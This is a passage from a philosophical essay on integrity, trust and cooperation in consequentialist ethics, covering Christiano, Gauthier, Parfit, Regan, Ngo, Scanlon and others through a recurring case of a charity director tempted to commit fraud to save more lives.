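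A commenter on *Integrity for consequentialists* thought none of this applied to an ideal utilitarian, who would simply do whatever had the best future effects, including effects on trust. Christiano replied that such a person should try to stop being an ideal utilitarian as soon as possible, and cited the hitchhiker case. The commenter accepted this but denied that it was an objection. As in the earlier dispute about self-effacing theories, the two sides agree about which character is better but disagree about the act. *Consequentialism Need Not Be Nearsighted* blames consequentialists' apparently bad decisions on short-sighted goals or poor decision theories. That diagnosis fits the hitchhiker case, but a hitchhiker who thinks only an act's effects can justify it will see no reason to pay once he is home.

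The integrity test is only a rough substitute for updateless reasoning. If two people try to think of the same number between 1 and 20, one could choose 17 and pretend that the other therefore knows it, but they would still usually lose. Christiano also denies that being disposed to bomb Moscow if Russia invades Latvia would guarantee that Russia stays out. In both cases, the agent pretends to have more control over other people's beliefs than he has.

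### Harsanyi and Gauthier

John Harsanyi used expectations to defend rule utilitarianism in the 1970s and 1980s. He argued that an act-utilitarian chooses each act separately and takes other people's behaviour as given, while rule-utilitarians commit themselves to a common rule, which changes what others expect and do. If people broke promises whenever this did slightly more good, nobody could safely plan around a promise, and fewer people would work now for a promise of later payment. Harsanyi called these losses assurance and incentive effects. They are ordinary causal effects of the commitment, but an act-utilitarian who considers one broken promise at a time will overlook most of them. Hayward (2023), in *Doing Our Best*, similarly argues that the moral reasons people accept partly shape the world they react to, so strict act-utilitarians can miss better outcomes.

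David Gauthier made a similar argument from self-interest in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). A "straightforward maximiser" does whatever is best for herself in each situation. A "constrained maximiser" cooperates with people she expects to cooperate too, even when she could gain by cheating them. Gauthier assumed that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing, though not infallibly.

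In one example, two people each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, she gets 0 and the other gets 3. Half the population are constrained maximisers. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate 80 per cent of the time, and otherwise neither cooperates. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward maximiser, she wrongly trusts him 20 per cent of the time.

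- A constrained maximiser gets 0.5 × (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1) + 0.5 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0) = 1.3 on average.
- A straightforward maximiser gets 0.5 × (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1) + 0.5 × 1 = 1.2.

If these chances are 60 and 40 per cent instead, the averages are 1.1 and 1.4, and cheating gives the better result. Gauthier's argument therefore depends on people being fairly good judges of one another.

Gauthier concluded that if it is rational to have the disposition, it is also rational to act on it. Parfit rejected this step. He thought it could be rational to make oneself disposed to act irrationally, for instance so that a robber's threats would have no effect. Railton likewise held that the best character can sometimes lead a person to act wrongly.

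### Acquiring a real aversion

Some effective altruists argued in 2022 that consequentialists should change their own motives. Suppose a patient in a city short of donor organs must choose between two equally skilled surgeons. Andrew would never murder a patient for organs, because he finds murder abhorrent. Bob wouldn't either, but only because he thinks the risk of discovery is too great. Most people would presumably choose Andrew, since Bob might misjudge the risk or correctly notice that on this occasion there isn't any. If patients can partly see what motivates their surgeons, acquiring a real aversion to murder would help Bob attract more patients and so do more good.

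This argument gives a consequentialist a new reason for honesty. In the model of a thousand temptations, Ana needed a rule because she made mistakes, but even a surgeon who never misjudged anything would benefit from an aversion that patients could detect. The argument also goes beyond the integrity test. Someone who applies that test will refuse in many cases where he could not be caught, but he still has to work out what others would think of him, and a clever argument might change his answer.

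The aversion has to be hard to undo. If Bob could switch it off whenever murder seemed useful, his patients would be almost as nervous as before. But an irrevocable aversion will sometimes stop him from doing what is best, so he has to weigh that loss against the value of the extra trust. The people who made the argument thought some such change would probably be worthwhile for most people, but they did not say how much change. For Ana, a strong but limited aversion to fraud looks better than an absolute one, because her donors have little to fear from a director who would commit fraud only to save a million people.

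### Whom people trust

The argument assumes that people trust those who reject harmful means, and psychologists have tested this. Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, told American participants how a partner had answered a moral dilemma. In the footbridge case, for example, someone can stop a runaway trolley from killing five workers only by pushing a large man in front of it. One partner said that killing is wrong even if it has good consequences, and the other said that it is better to save five lives than one. In most of the studies, participants then played a trust game in which they could send some of their money to the partner. The experimenter multiplied this amount, and the partner decided how much to return.

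The table shows the average share of their money that participants sent. The trapdoor case replaces the push with a switch that drops the man onto the track. In the switch case, the trolley can be diverted onto a track where it will kill one worker. In the soldier case, an officer can kill a trapped soldier who is begging not to be left for the enemy to torture to death.

| Case | Participants | Sent to partner who rejects the killing | Sent to partner who accepts it |
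|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge, imaginary money | 219 | 63% | 40% |
| Footbridge, real money | 144 | 59% | 40% |
| Trapdoor | 101 | 67% | 56% |
| Switch | 122 | 53% | 59% |
| Soldier | 145 | 51% | 64% |

The difference in the switch case was not statistically significant. A larger study of 740 people again found a clear difference in transfers for the footbridge but none for the switch. Everett and colleagues conclude that participants trusted partners who respected other people and did not treat them as mere means, and that a blanket rule against killing mattered less. This fits the integrity test fairly well, because it suggests people object more to being used than to a concern for numbers.

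The results give weaker support to the idea that others reward the right motive. In a final study with 454 participants, the soldier asked either to be killed or not to be killed. As long as the partner's verdict respected the soldier's wishes, the partner's reasons made no significant difference to ratings or transfers. Andrew and Bob also reach the same verdict for different reasons, so this result counts somewhat against the prediction that patients will prefer Andrew. But another study found that participants thought better of a partner who endorsed pushing the man if he said the decision had been difficult, though they did not send him significantly more money. Participants also knew little about how their partners would behave, whereas patients might have years to observe a surgeon.

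In Edge's *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman asked Crockett whether people like deontology or trustworthiness itself. She answered that people infer trustworthiness from the judgements and decisions they observe, because they can't observe anyone's thoughts directly. The inference may be wrong, and the experiments measured whom participants trusted without testing whether that trust was deserved.

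Later work separated the utilitarian's willingness to harm from her concern for everyone's welfare. Everett and several colleagues examined the two attitudes in *The costs of being consequentialist* (2018), which reports four studies with 2,086 participants. *Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis* (2021) examined them using dilemmas about the COVID-19 pandemic, with 23,929 participants in 22 countries. Of these, 17,591 contributed ratings of trust and 12,638 behavioural measures. On both kinds of measure, participants placed less trust in leaders who endorsed harming some people to help others, and more in leaders who endorsed impartial concern for everyone. Michigan State University, where one of the researchers works, illustrates impartial concern with a leader who tries to save the most lives around the world instead of favouring her own citizens.

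Ana might therefore have a better reputation if she cares how many people she saves but refuses to defraud anyone to save them. The pandemic study doesn't show how people would judge her at n = 1,000,000, because its summary figures concern the two attitudes in general, not how large a benefit would excuse a harm.

Attempts to replicate the original finding have had mixed results. FORRT's *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists a successful replication by Bostyn and Roets from 2017. But Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023) got a different result in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, a study whose methods were reviewed and accepted before they collected any data. Each participant played nine trust games, and in eight of them first learnt whether the partner would divert leaking gas away from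 a room of patients and towards a single soldier. The researchers recruited 1,400 people and excluded 470, mostly because of a comprehension question that may have been confusing, but the main results were much the same with everyone included.

Participants mostly trusted people who agreed with them. On a five-point scale, those who would divert the gas rated partners who would also divert it 1.22 points higher than partners who would not. Those who would not divert it rated partners who would 0.79 points lower than partners who would not. Since most participants favoured diverting the gas, utilitarian partners received higher trust ratings overall. Trust in those partners rose slightly when there were more patients. It made no clear difference whether the harm to the soldier was a means of saving the patients or a side effect, which counts somewhat against the explanation in terms of mere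 means.

Bostyn and colleagues tested variants of only one dilemma, although their pilot study found the same preference for like-minded partners in the footbridge case. But in the footbridge studies by Everett and colleagues, participants who would push the man generally showed no preference for partners who agreed with them. The safest conclusion is that a willingness to use people reduces trust among those who think it wrong, so anyone who applies the integrity test has to ask whose trust she would lose.

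### The neighbours' approval

That question is the basis of the best-known criticism of the test. Hoffman, in *Taking integrity literally*, imagines that Anne Frank's family is hiding in your attic and the Nazis are at the door. If you pretend that your neighbours know what kind of person you are, you must count their disappointment that you oppose the murder of the Jews. You must also imagine that they would have reported you, so you could not have protected the family at all. The test then seems to count against hiding the family for the same reason it counted against revealing the secret.

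Christiano replied that you need only imagine your neighbours knowing that you would act subversively if you were a dissident, not that you are one. Hoffman answered that this isn't safe either, because the Nazis distrusted independent people, even those who largely agreed with them, and many other groups punish members who seem to have principles of their own. He thinks the neighbours' disapproval should have little or no moral weight, however dangerous it may be.

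The reply shows how much the test depends on how an agent describes the kind of person he is. "The kind who hides this family", "the kind who follows his conscience" and "the kind who deceives murderers" all fit the same act, but people would respond to them differently. A defender can choose the description that gives the right verdict, but then he needs some other way to know which verdict is right. Hoffman suspects that the answer lies in the difference between the parts of a relationship where people cooperate by sharing information and the parts where they are opponents trying to conceal it. This would explain why the Nazis have no claim to an honest answer and why Ana's officials do, since they read her report as colleagues trying to save lives.

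Hoffman also wants a kind of integrity that does not depend on an audience. He noticed that when he was running late, he always told friends he would arrive sooner than he did. Christiano had explained this habit as a way of looking good, because a friend who expects you at 12:05 and sees you at 12:10 will blame five minutes of the delay on bad luck. Hoffman mostly broke the habit by picturing the journey as if he didn't care when it ended, and he now sometimes arrives early. He concludes that honesty requires keeping beliefs separate from wishes. Ana needs to be able to do this before she can apply any test that depends on n.

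### Lies, retaliation and Christiano's doubts

The integrity test allows some lies and broken promises. *Integrity for consequentialists* treats breaking a promise as one drawback among others, and Christiano says he will probably lie if someone asks a question he doesn't want to answer and a refusal would give the answer away. This is consistent with the test, because people who knew he did this would understand why and might do the same. But a commenter suggested a better policy: refusing some harmless questions too, so that a refusal reveals nothing. This would cause a few awkward silences, but others could still believe whatever he does say.

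Retaliation is more troubling. In the original post, Christiano was willing to do malicious things with no direct good consequences to someone who had wronged him believing they would not suffer for it. As in the hitchhiker case, people who foresee revenge have a reason not to provoke it. But keeping a promise to a driver benefits the person who trusted you, while revenge hurts someone the threat has already failed to deter, and can hurt an innocent person if the avenger is mistaken about who wronged him.

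About six years later, Christiano wrote in a comment that he still broadly endorsed the post but had become more hesitant about retaliation. He was now mostly unwilling to do such malicious things unless the other person had accepted the risk, for example by signing a contract or putting down a deposit. He had also become more sympathetic to a consequentialist argument for integrity, that one's own choices are evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will choose. But he no longer thought this kind of justification was the most important. He now took other moral intuitions and norms more seriously, and suspected that his earlier attempts to derive them from consequences had involved "some motivated cognition and philosophical error".

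## Duties to other agents: cooperation, honesty and limits on taking

In the integrity test, Ana asks what other people would think of her if they knew how she decides. Those people make decisions too, and many accept much the same morality as she does. This suggests two further ways to assess a moral theory, which are to ask what happens when everyone in a group follows it and whether they could all agree to it.

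### Two parents

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines two parents who cannot communicate. Each can either benefit his own child or give the other's child a larger benefit. Suppose the benefits are 5 and 10. Whatever the other parent does, a parent secures 5 more for his own child by favouring that child. The child gets 15 instead of 10 if the other parent is generous, and 5 instead of 0 if he isn't. But if both parents do what is best for their own child, each child gets only 5, whereas each would have got 10 if both parents had favoured the other's child.

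Parfit calls a theory that tells parents to do this "directly collectively self-defeating". If everyone in the group successfully follows it, each person is certain to achieve the aims it gives them less well than if nobody had followed it. Only agent-relative theories have this problem. If a group with shared aims produces the best outcome open to it, no member could have improved the outcome by acting differently, so every member has done what act-consequentialism requires. Two parents who cared equally about both children would each give 10 to the other's child.

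Egoism is also collectively self-defeating, but Parfit doesn't think this counts against it, because egoism is a theory about what is rational for one individual. He thinks it does count against a moral theory. On most views, including Kant's, morality is about how we should all act, and a moral theory is a bad answer to that question if everyone's moral aims are frustrated when everyone follows it. Parfit also argues that ordinary morality comes close to correcting itself. If the parents could talk, each would have a duty to his own child to propose that they both promise not to favour their own children, because the joint promise would bring his child 10 instead of 5.

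His remedy is to revise ordinary morality where it defeats itself. Ideally, everyone should do what achieves each person's moral aims better. If some people won't cooperate, each person should still cooperate when enough others will, and the structure of the case determines how many are enough. Suppose twenty parents have 10 units each. A parent can spend them on her own child or contribute them to a project that turns them into 40, shared equally among all twenty children. If she contributes, her child loses 10 units and gets back only 2. If nobody contributes, every child has 10, and if everybody does, every child has 40. Once six parents contribute, their own children get 12 each, more than they would have had with no project. So each parent ought to contribute if she believes there will be at least six contributors. Ellis's complaint that deontologists' thresholds are arbitrary therefore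 doesn't apply to this one.

Parfit allows exceptions for love. Suppose two strangers each have four children in mortal danger, and each can save either one of his own or three of the other's. If they love their children, they may save two children between them when they could have saved six. Parfit thinks it may be better on the whole to have such love, even if fewer children are saved.

Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, strongly rejects the claim that ordinary morality fails on its own terms. Other critics have argued that ordinary morality already contains rules or assumptions that keep it from defeating itself. Their argument is plausible for parents who know each other, since most people would think it unfair to accept help for their child and give none, but less plausible for the case Parfit describes, which involves strangers who cannot communicate.

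### When everyone acts wrongly and everyone is glad

The same structure can arise for constraints, because people must sometimes choose between carrying out their own duties and enabling others to carry out more of theirs. In *Non-Compliance Shouldn't Be Better*, Semrau and Forcehimes (2019) use it to argue against theories that try to capture constraints by ranking outcomes from the agent's own position. They hold that a moral theory is implausible if it allows a case in which each person would have more reason to prefer the outcome of everyone acting wrongly to the outcome of everyone acting rightly.

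Hammerton (2020), in *Agent-Relative Consequentialism and Collective Self-Defeat*, retells their example of Charlie and Debbie, who have a powerful desire to kill. Each will freely kill three children unless someone intervenes, and each has a drug. Debbie can use hers to reduce her own killings by one or Charlie's by two, and Charlie has the corresponding choice. Suppose Debbie ranks outcomes as Ana did, counting each of her own killings as −40 and each of Charlie's as −1. The table shows her scores.

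| | Charlie treats himself | Charlie treats Debbie |
|---|---|---|
| Debbie treats herself | −82 (two killings each) | −3 (Charlie kills three) |
| Debbie treats Charlie | −120 (Debbie kills three) | −41 (one killing each) |

Whatever Charlie does, Debbie's score is higher if she treats herself, so she ought to treat herself. The same is true for Charlie. If both do as they ought, each kills two children, but if both act wrongly, each kills one, and both should prefer that outcome.

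The moment-relative ranking that Ana used to deal with her own later deceptions avoids this result. It gives heavy weight only to the act the agent is now deciding on, and giving someone a drug is not a killing. All the later killings therefore count equally, and Debbie ought to treat Charlie. But the problem returns when many people face a minimising case at once. Suppose each of 100 directors can file one false report that would stop two strangers from deceiving anyone. If a director's present deception counts as 40 and every other deception as 1, each ought to refuse, since her report prevents only 2. If all refuse, the strangers commit 200 deceptions and every director scores the outcome at −200. If all file, each scores it at −40 for her own report and −99 for the others', or −139. Every director therefore prefers that they all act wrongly. The ranking allows this because it gives her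 own deception a finite weight, which also makes it sensitive to scale. Under an absolute constraint, she would rank any outcome in which she deceives someone below any in which she doesn't.

Hammerton replies that the objection is essentially Parfit's problem, or similar enough for the same solution to work. It therefore affects agent-relative theories generally, and consequentialists can adopt Parfit's solution. They can't add a separate rule requiring cooperation, since their theory has only one rule, but they can change how agents rank outcomes. In cases like Debbie's, each agent would rank the outcome in which everyone cooperates above every outcome in which someone doesn't. If only some people will cooperate, an agent would rank being one of enough cooperators above not being one. Hammerton answers the complaint that this is ad hoc by arguing that a small revision in response to a serious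 objection is legitimate, and that this one corrects the mistake of considering the effects of each person's act while ignoring the effects of what people do together.

This solves Debbie's problem but creates a serious one in the case of the 100 directors. The revised ranking puts the outcome in which they all file false reports at the top, so each ought to file hers if the others will. She would be deceiving someone to prevent two deceptions by other people, which is what a constraint forbids. A defender could limit the revision to cases where cooperating involves no present breach of the constraint. That would save the constraint, but every director would still have reason to wish that they had all broken it.

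Cases like this are also a problem for agent-neutral theories. In *A Fault Line in Ethical Theory*, Nair describes two people who have each hired three assassins and can each push a button. If neither pushes, each is responsible for one murder. If both push, each is responsible for two. If only one pushes, he is responsible for none and the other for three. Nair thinks that common sense tells each of them to push whatever the other does. A ranking shared by everyone could support that verdict only if it ranked two murders each best and one murder each worst. But both people ought to prefer one murder each to two, and Nair finds it hard to deny that an outcome everyone ought to prefer is better. A shared ranking therefore can't reproduce the commonsense verdict, while an agent-relative ranking reproduces it but leads to an outcome that both should regret. Common sense may not have a firm view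 about these buttons, though, since calling off one's own assassins is not much like refusing to kill.

### Whiff and Poof

Even people with the same aims can fail as a group, though in a milder way. As Hayward points out, an option is best only relative to the other options, and a person's options often depend on what other people will do. Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980) is about this dependence.

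*Co-operative Utilitarianism* gives an example in which Whiff and Poof each have a button. If both push, they produce 10 units of good. If neither pushes, they produce 6, and if only one pushes, they produce nothing. Suppose neither pushes. Each has done the best he could given what the other did, because pushing alone would have reduced the good from 6 units to 0. Both have therefore satisfied act-consequentialism, although they would also have satisfied it by both pushing, which would have produced 10. Parfit says of a similar case that consequentialism fails to direct people towards the best outcome, though it does not direct them away from it.

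A rule that told everyone to push would produce 10 if both followed it. But if Poof refused to push, Whiff would produce nothing by following the rule, when he could have produced 6 by not pushing. Act-consequentialism gets the best from each person given what the other does, while the rule gets the best from the pair if both comply. Regan wanted a theory that does both, so that its followers, however many there are, produce the best outcome they can together given how everyone else behaves. He called this property "adaptability".

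According to Regan, no theory that is "exclusively act-oriented" can have every property that utilitarians have wanted. The button example shows why, assuming that such a theory judges people only by which buttons they push and always leaves each person some right act. If Whiff pushes and Poof doesn't, the result is 0, so an adaptable theory can't count Whiff's pushing as right. When Poof doesn't push, then, Whiff must be right not to push. By the same reasoning, Poof is right not to push when Whiff doesn't. So if neither pushes, both follow the theory, but they produce 6 when together they could have produced 10, which means the theory isn't adaptable.

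Regan's solution was to make the way people decide part of what the theory requires. As *Co-operative Utilitarianism* explains, each agent should first identify the others who are willing and able to cooperate in producing the best consequences. He should then do his part in the best plan for that group, given what everyone outside it will do. If Poof is willing, both push. If Poof has decided on other grounds not to push, Whiff leaves his button alone, which yields 6. Two cooperators can't end up with 6, as they could under act-consequentialism, because an agent who refrains without looking for a partner has skipped a required step. Regan's guarantee requires giving up the clean separation between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure.

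It is harder to say what Whiff should do when he is unsure whether Poof will push. Sobel (2010), in *Utilitarianism and Cooperation*, notes that Regan deals only with "fully objective" theories, on which obligations depend on the agent's situation and not on his possibly mistaken beliefs about it. If we add a rule for risk and let p be the chance that Poof pushes, then pushing has an expected value of 10p and not pushing has one of 6(1 − p), so Whiff should push if p is above 0.375. But whether Poof pushes may depend on how likely he thinks Whiff is to push, which depends on Whiff's estimate of him. If each thinks the other is only 30 per cent likely to push, neither will push and they will produce 6, however much good will they have. They need some way of showing each other that they are willing to push, which gives cooperators a strong reason to be honest with one another.

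Regan's theory protects the other charity only if its director is willing to cooperate. If he also wants to save as many people as possible, the best joint plan at n = 11 is for him to hand over the money openly, without a false report. If he refuses, he is outside the cooperating group, and Ana should do whatever has the best outcome given his behaviour. When only lives count, she should defraud him to save one extra person. In the minimising variant, the two directors who are about to deceive their donors are also outside the group, so if deceptions make outcomes worse, Ana should deceive her own donors. The theory responds fully to scale and explains rightness by outcomes, but it does not contain a constraint. *Doing Wrong with Others* (Baum 2025) develops a "multi-agent consequentialism" for collective action problems.

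### Care, cooperation and deference

Ana's treatment of the uncooperative director seems wrong partly because he has plans of his own, which are not just obstacles to hers. In 2022 Ngo, who defined scope-sensitive ethics, tried to account for this by distinguishing three ways of being altruistic towards someone. Care-morality means caring about how well their life goes. Cooperation-morality means caring about their ability to achieve their own goals, and it supports honesty, fairness and much of what deontologists recommend. Deference-morality means wanting to obey them, and it supports loyalty, humility and respect for authority.

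Ngo argues that care, cooperation and deference each suit a different relationship, and that philosophers are wrong to treat them as rivals. Care fits animals, infants and future people, who are much less capable than the agent or can't decide for themselves. Cooperation fits people of roughly equal ability, and deference fits more capable people who have earned trust, such as good leaders. He suggests this is one reason it is hard to build an AI system that follows its users' intentions, since obedience comes unnaturally to an agent more capable than those around it. Someone who shows only care towards her equals will end up in conflict with them even if she means well, because they value things besides their own welfare, may disagree with her about what their welfare is, and can't be sure of her motives.

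Ana should care about the beneficiaries of both charities, and if she considers nobody else, she will take the money at n = 11. But the other charity's staff are her equals, and they have decided how to use their money. A false report makes them carry out her decision while they believe it is their own. Ngo's distinction therefore provides a reason against the fraud that does not depend on how many people die, although it doesn't settle how strong that reason is.

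He also asks whether principles such as honesty belong to an agent's values or to her strategies for getting what she values. One reason to treat them as values is that people care about honesty for its own sake, probably because this was the most robust way for evolution to make them reliable cooperators. They might still care about honesty if it stopped being useful, just as most people would still want love in the world if it had no use. One reason to treat them as strategies is that an agent who values cooperation for its own sake and also has practical reasons to cooperate seems to count the same thing twice. Honesty is also hard to turn into a goal, since few people want as much honesty in the universe as possible.

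If honesty is only a strategy, Ana has no reason to be honest where dishonesty works better, and in the two-charities case nobody will find out. If honesty is one of her values, she still has a reason, but she needs to explain why the value isn't something to maximise. Ngo compromises by treating cooperation mostly as a strategy, which he follows in the form of strong principles. He defends these principles partly by the benefits of repeated dealings and partly by theories such as updateless decision theory, on which an agent keeps commitments she would have made. But he also cares, for its own sake, about existing people's ability to pursue their goals, and he prioritises preserving that ability over increasing it. This priority is a reason not to take what others already have in order to give a similar amount elsewhere. On its own, it wouldn't stop Ana from deceiving one donor to save two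 others from deception, because all three donors could lose something they already have.

Cooperation and deference also leave people open to exploitation. Liars can exploit someone who always tells the truth, and a cult leader can exploit an obedient follower. Ngo concludes that people also need attitudes for deterring and punishing exploiters, and he points out that much of morality consists in coordinating such pressure. This is surely right, but retaliation can be dangerous. If two honest directors each answer suspected fraud with fraud, a single accounting error could leave them defrauding each other for years. A milder response, such as auditing the suspect's reports or refusing to deal with him, protects the victim almost as well and does less harm if the suspicion is mistaken.

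### Principles nobody could reasonably reject

Agreement-based theories start from the idea that people of equal standing owe one another a justification. In the best known, T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if it breaks the principles for living together that no one could reasonably reject. To test a principle that permits some act, we compare the strongest objection any individual could make to permitting the act with the strongest objection any individual could make to forbidding it. If permitting it is much worse for someone than forbidding it would be for anyone, that person can reasonably reject the principle.

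The test readily supports a principle against deceit. People plan their lives around what others tell them, so a principle that let anyone mislead them for a modest benefit would take away much of their control over those plans. Under a principle that forbids deceit, a would-be deceiver loses only that benefit, and he can't reasonably demand that others give up so much control for it. The principle needs exceptions, such as for lying to a murderer about where his intended victim is, because the victim's objection to a ban on such lies is much stronger than the murderer's objection to being misled.

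Scanlon compares objections one person at a time and does not add them up. In his example, Jones is trapped under equipment in a television station's transmitter room, where he is getting painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match for millions of viewers. Each viewer would lose only a few minutes of football, which is far less serious than an hour of agony, so the station must rescue him at once however many people are watching. A utilitarian would have to delay the rescue if the audience were large enough.

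This refusal to add makes Ana's case difficult. If a principle permits the fraud, each of the ten can object that he will die, and if a principle forbids it, each of the n people can make the same objection. Scanlon allows numbers to break such a tie, because otherwise the additional person could complain that her life had made no difference. At n = 11, the tie-breaker favours taking the money, but the officials and everyone else who relies on such reports object to the deception. If their objection is strong enough to prevail over the eleventh person's, it is hard to see why it should not also prevail at n = 1,000,000, since none of the million has a stronger objection than the eleventh person.

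A contractualist can avoid this by letting people pool their objections when the harms they face are similarly serious. The viewers' small losses would still never add up to Jones's agony, but a million deaths would count for far more than ten. Ana could then weigh the deception against the extra lives saved, taking the money at n = 1,000,000 and refusing it at n = 11. This seems the best version of the view for her case, but it brings back the question of where the threshold lies, which comparing individuals' objections does not answer.

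In the minimising variant, Ana's donor would lose as much from being deceived as each of the other two donors would, so if we look only at those losses, the tie-breaker favours deceiving him. Contractualists reply that we have to judge the principle rather than the single act, and that every donor has a reason to object to a principle that would make directors' word unreliable. Rule-consequentialists also appeal to lost trust, but they count the total good a rule would do rather than its effect on each donor.

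### Enough and as good

Ana's fraud takes money as well as deceiving people, and philosophers have a separate tradition about taking. John Locke thought people could acquire unowned land by working on it, as long as there was "enough, and as good" left for others. Read strictly, this condition, known as the Lockean proviso, seems to forbid all taking when a resource is scarce. Suppose the last person finds nothing left. The person before him took the last share and failed to leave enough, so she was not entitled to it. But then the person before her had left nothing she was free to take, so he was not entitled to his share either, and the same reasoning applies to everyone back to the first person.

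Nozick therefore weakened the proviso. On his version, taking something may leave others with less to take, but it must not leave them worse off overall than if nobody could own it. A man may not take the only water hole in a desert and charge what he likes. A researcher who makes a new drug from common materials may set her own price, because people who can't afford it are no worse off than they would have been without her. The proviso still applies after the acquisition. If a man owns one of several water holes and all the others dry up through no fault of his, he may no longer exclude thirsty people from his.

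Gauthier used a related proviso to settle what people may bring to a bargain. Roughly, nobody may improve his own position through interactions that leave others worse off than they would have been without him. This clearly distinguishes Ana from the other director. Without Ana, the ten people would live, so she makes them worse off by taking the money. The other director doesn't make the n people worse off by keeping the charity's money, because they would still die if the charity did not exist. Strictly, Gauthier's proviso concerns people who take things for themselves, whereas Ana takes the money for those she wants to save. But it would be strange if giving away the proceeds were enough to make a theft permissible, so it is natural to extend the proviso to her.

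Ana can apply the proviso without estimating n, because she only has to ask whether anyone would be worse off than if she had stayed away. For the same reason, the proviso is insensitive to scale, as Nozick's side constraints are. It forbids the fraud even at n = 1,000,000, because the ten are worse off and the million cannot compensate them for their deaths. It would permit the transfer if the other charity were going to waste the money, since the ten would then be no worse off, although the false report would still be a deception. The charity's claim would also be weaker if, instead of money, it held the entire supply of a drug that grew wild until the charity fenced off the land. The n people could then complain that they would otherwise have been able to pick the drug themselves, and the proviso would support their complaint.

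### Rules as cheap bargains

If morality depends on what people could agree to, it seems to require endless negotiation, real or imagined. The cognitive scientists Sydney Levine, Nick Chater, Joshua Tenenbaum and Fiery Cushman have proposed an account of how people avoid this, called resource-rational contractualism. A method is "resource-rational" if it makes the best use of limited time and mental effort. On their account, the ideal moral judgement is the one that rational bargainers would agree on, and people approximate it with methods that take less time and effort, such as following a rule or comparing everyone's gains and losses. When neither gives a satisfactory answer, people can imagine the bargain itself.

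The theory is a hypothesis about moral psychology, and it explains why the same person can sound like a deontologist in one case and a utilitarian in the next. Someone who believes in queueing will usually let a person with a nosebleed go straight to the washroom sink. She still accepts the rule, but she can see that nearly everyone in the queue would have agreed to this exception if asked in advance, because each of them might one day need it.

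Whether imagining the bargain is worth the effort depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule departs from what people would agree to in 3 per cent of cases, while imagining the bargain gets it wrong in 1 per cent but takes 1 unit of effort. If a mistake is as bad as spending L units of effort, the expected loss is 0.03L from following the rule and 0.01L + 1 from imagining the bargain, so the rule is better only when L is below 50. Ana could therefore refuse without reflection at n = 11, where she risks losing one life, and reconsider when the apparent stakes are enormous. This resembles Hare's two-level account, except that the higher level of thinking looks for an agreement. It is open to the same self-deception, since a person who wants other people's money may too easily imagine that they consent.

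Ana's conclusion would depend on who takes part in the imagined bargain and what they know. Suppose the ten and the n people know which charity each depends on. The ten have no reason to accept a transfer that will kill them, however large n is, so there is no agreement and the money stays where it is. Now suppose each person knows only that they are equally likely to be any of the n + 10 people. At n = 11, a transfer raises each person's chance of survival from 10/21 to 11/21, or from about 48 to 52 per cent. At n = 1,000,000, the chance rises from about 0.001 to about 99.999 per cent. Everyone would accept the transfer in both cases, though at n = 11 they might well reject a general permission for secret fraud, because the loss of trust would harm them more than the small gain would help. They would be much less likely to insist on honesty at n = 1,000,000.

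Levine and a different group of colleagues applied the theory to artificial intelligence in 2025. They proposed that AI systems should use similar shortcuts to approximate the agreements that the people affected would reach, because getting real agreement for every decision would be too slow and expensive.

Bargaining also favours those who lose little if talks fail, such as a rich charity that can hold out for better terms than a poor one. Describing how people approximate such bargains doesn't show that the terms are fair. Infants and animals can't bargain. Somebody could speak for them, but the other parties would have no self-interested reason to listen. Ngo's care-morality, by contrast, doesn't require them to have anything to offer.

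## Whether these theories are still consequentialist

Scanlon does not present contractualism as a form of consequentialism. Hooker and Portmore both call their own theories consequentialist, although Hooker judges acts by a code and Portmore lets each agent rank outcomes differently. Whether they are right depends on how consequentialism is defined, and philosophers' definitions classify the theories very differently. The disagreement is partly about the word, but it is also about what makes Ana's fraud wrong.

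### Four tests

Elizabeth Anscombe introduced the word "consequentialism" in 1958. According to Pettit's *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited* (2024), she applied it to almost any view that does not absolutely forbid any act, however unappealing. Michael Moore's threshold deontology is consequentialist by that standard, because it may require torture when enough is at stake. Later writers have used other tests.

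Under the most permissive test, a theory is consequentialist if some ranking of outcomes would give the same verdicts. Even an absolute ban on fraud can pass, because the Footian Procedure can turn the ban into a ranking.

Pettit requires the ranking to be agent-neutral. He argues that consequentialism began as a generalisation of utilitarianism that recognised goods other than happiness but still gave everyone the same aims. A good described as "my welfare" therefore can't determine which acts are right. A consequentialist also can't tell Ana to show respect in her own dealings instead of promoting respect everywhere, because that amounts to telling her to promote her own respectful conduct, which is an agent-relative good.

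By Portmore's test, a theory is consequentialist if an agent's reasons for preferring some outcomes to others explain why her acts are right or wrong. By a last test, a theory is consequentialist if each act is right or wrong because of its own outcome, and not because of a rule or principle that covers it.

| Theory | Some ranking gives its verdicts | It ranks outcomes the same way for everyone | Reasons to prefer outcomes explain rightness | It judges each act by its own outcome |
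|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute side constraints | Usually | No | No | No |
| Thresholds | Usually | No | No | In part |
| Portmore's Kantsequentialism | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, as part of a course of action |
| Railton's sophisticated consequentialism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hooker's rule-consequentialism | Usually | Yes, when it compares codes | No | No |
| Regan's cooperative theory | If outcomes include how people decide | Yes | In part | No, it also judges how people decide |
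| Scanlon's contractualism | Usually | No | No | No |

Christiano's integrity test has no row because it is a decision procedure, which people could combine with several criteria of rightness.

Almost every theory passes the first test, so it does little to distinguish them. Pettit's definition counts Hooker's theory as consequentialist, because Hooker chooses the code by its value for everybody, but it excludes Portmore's. Portmore's definition does the reverse. Philippa Foot would have sympathised with Portmore, since she thought the move from acts to rules gave up one of the main things that made utilitarianism attractive. To decide whether she was right, we need to know what that attraction was.

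### The Compelling Idea

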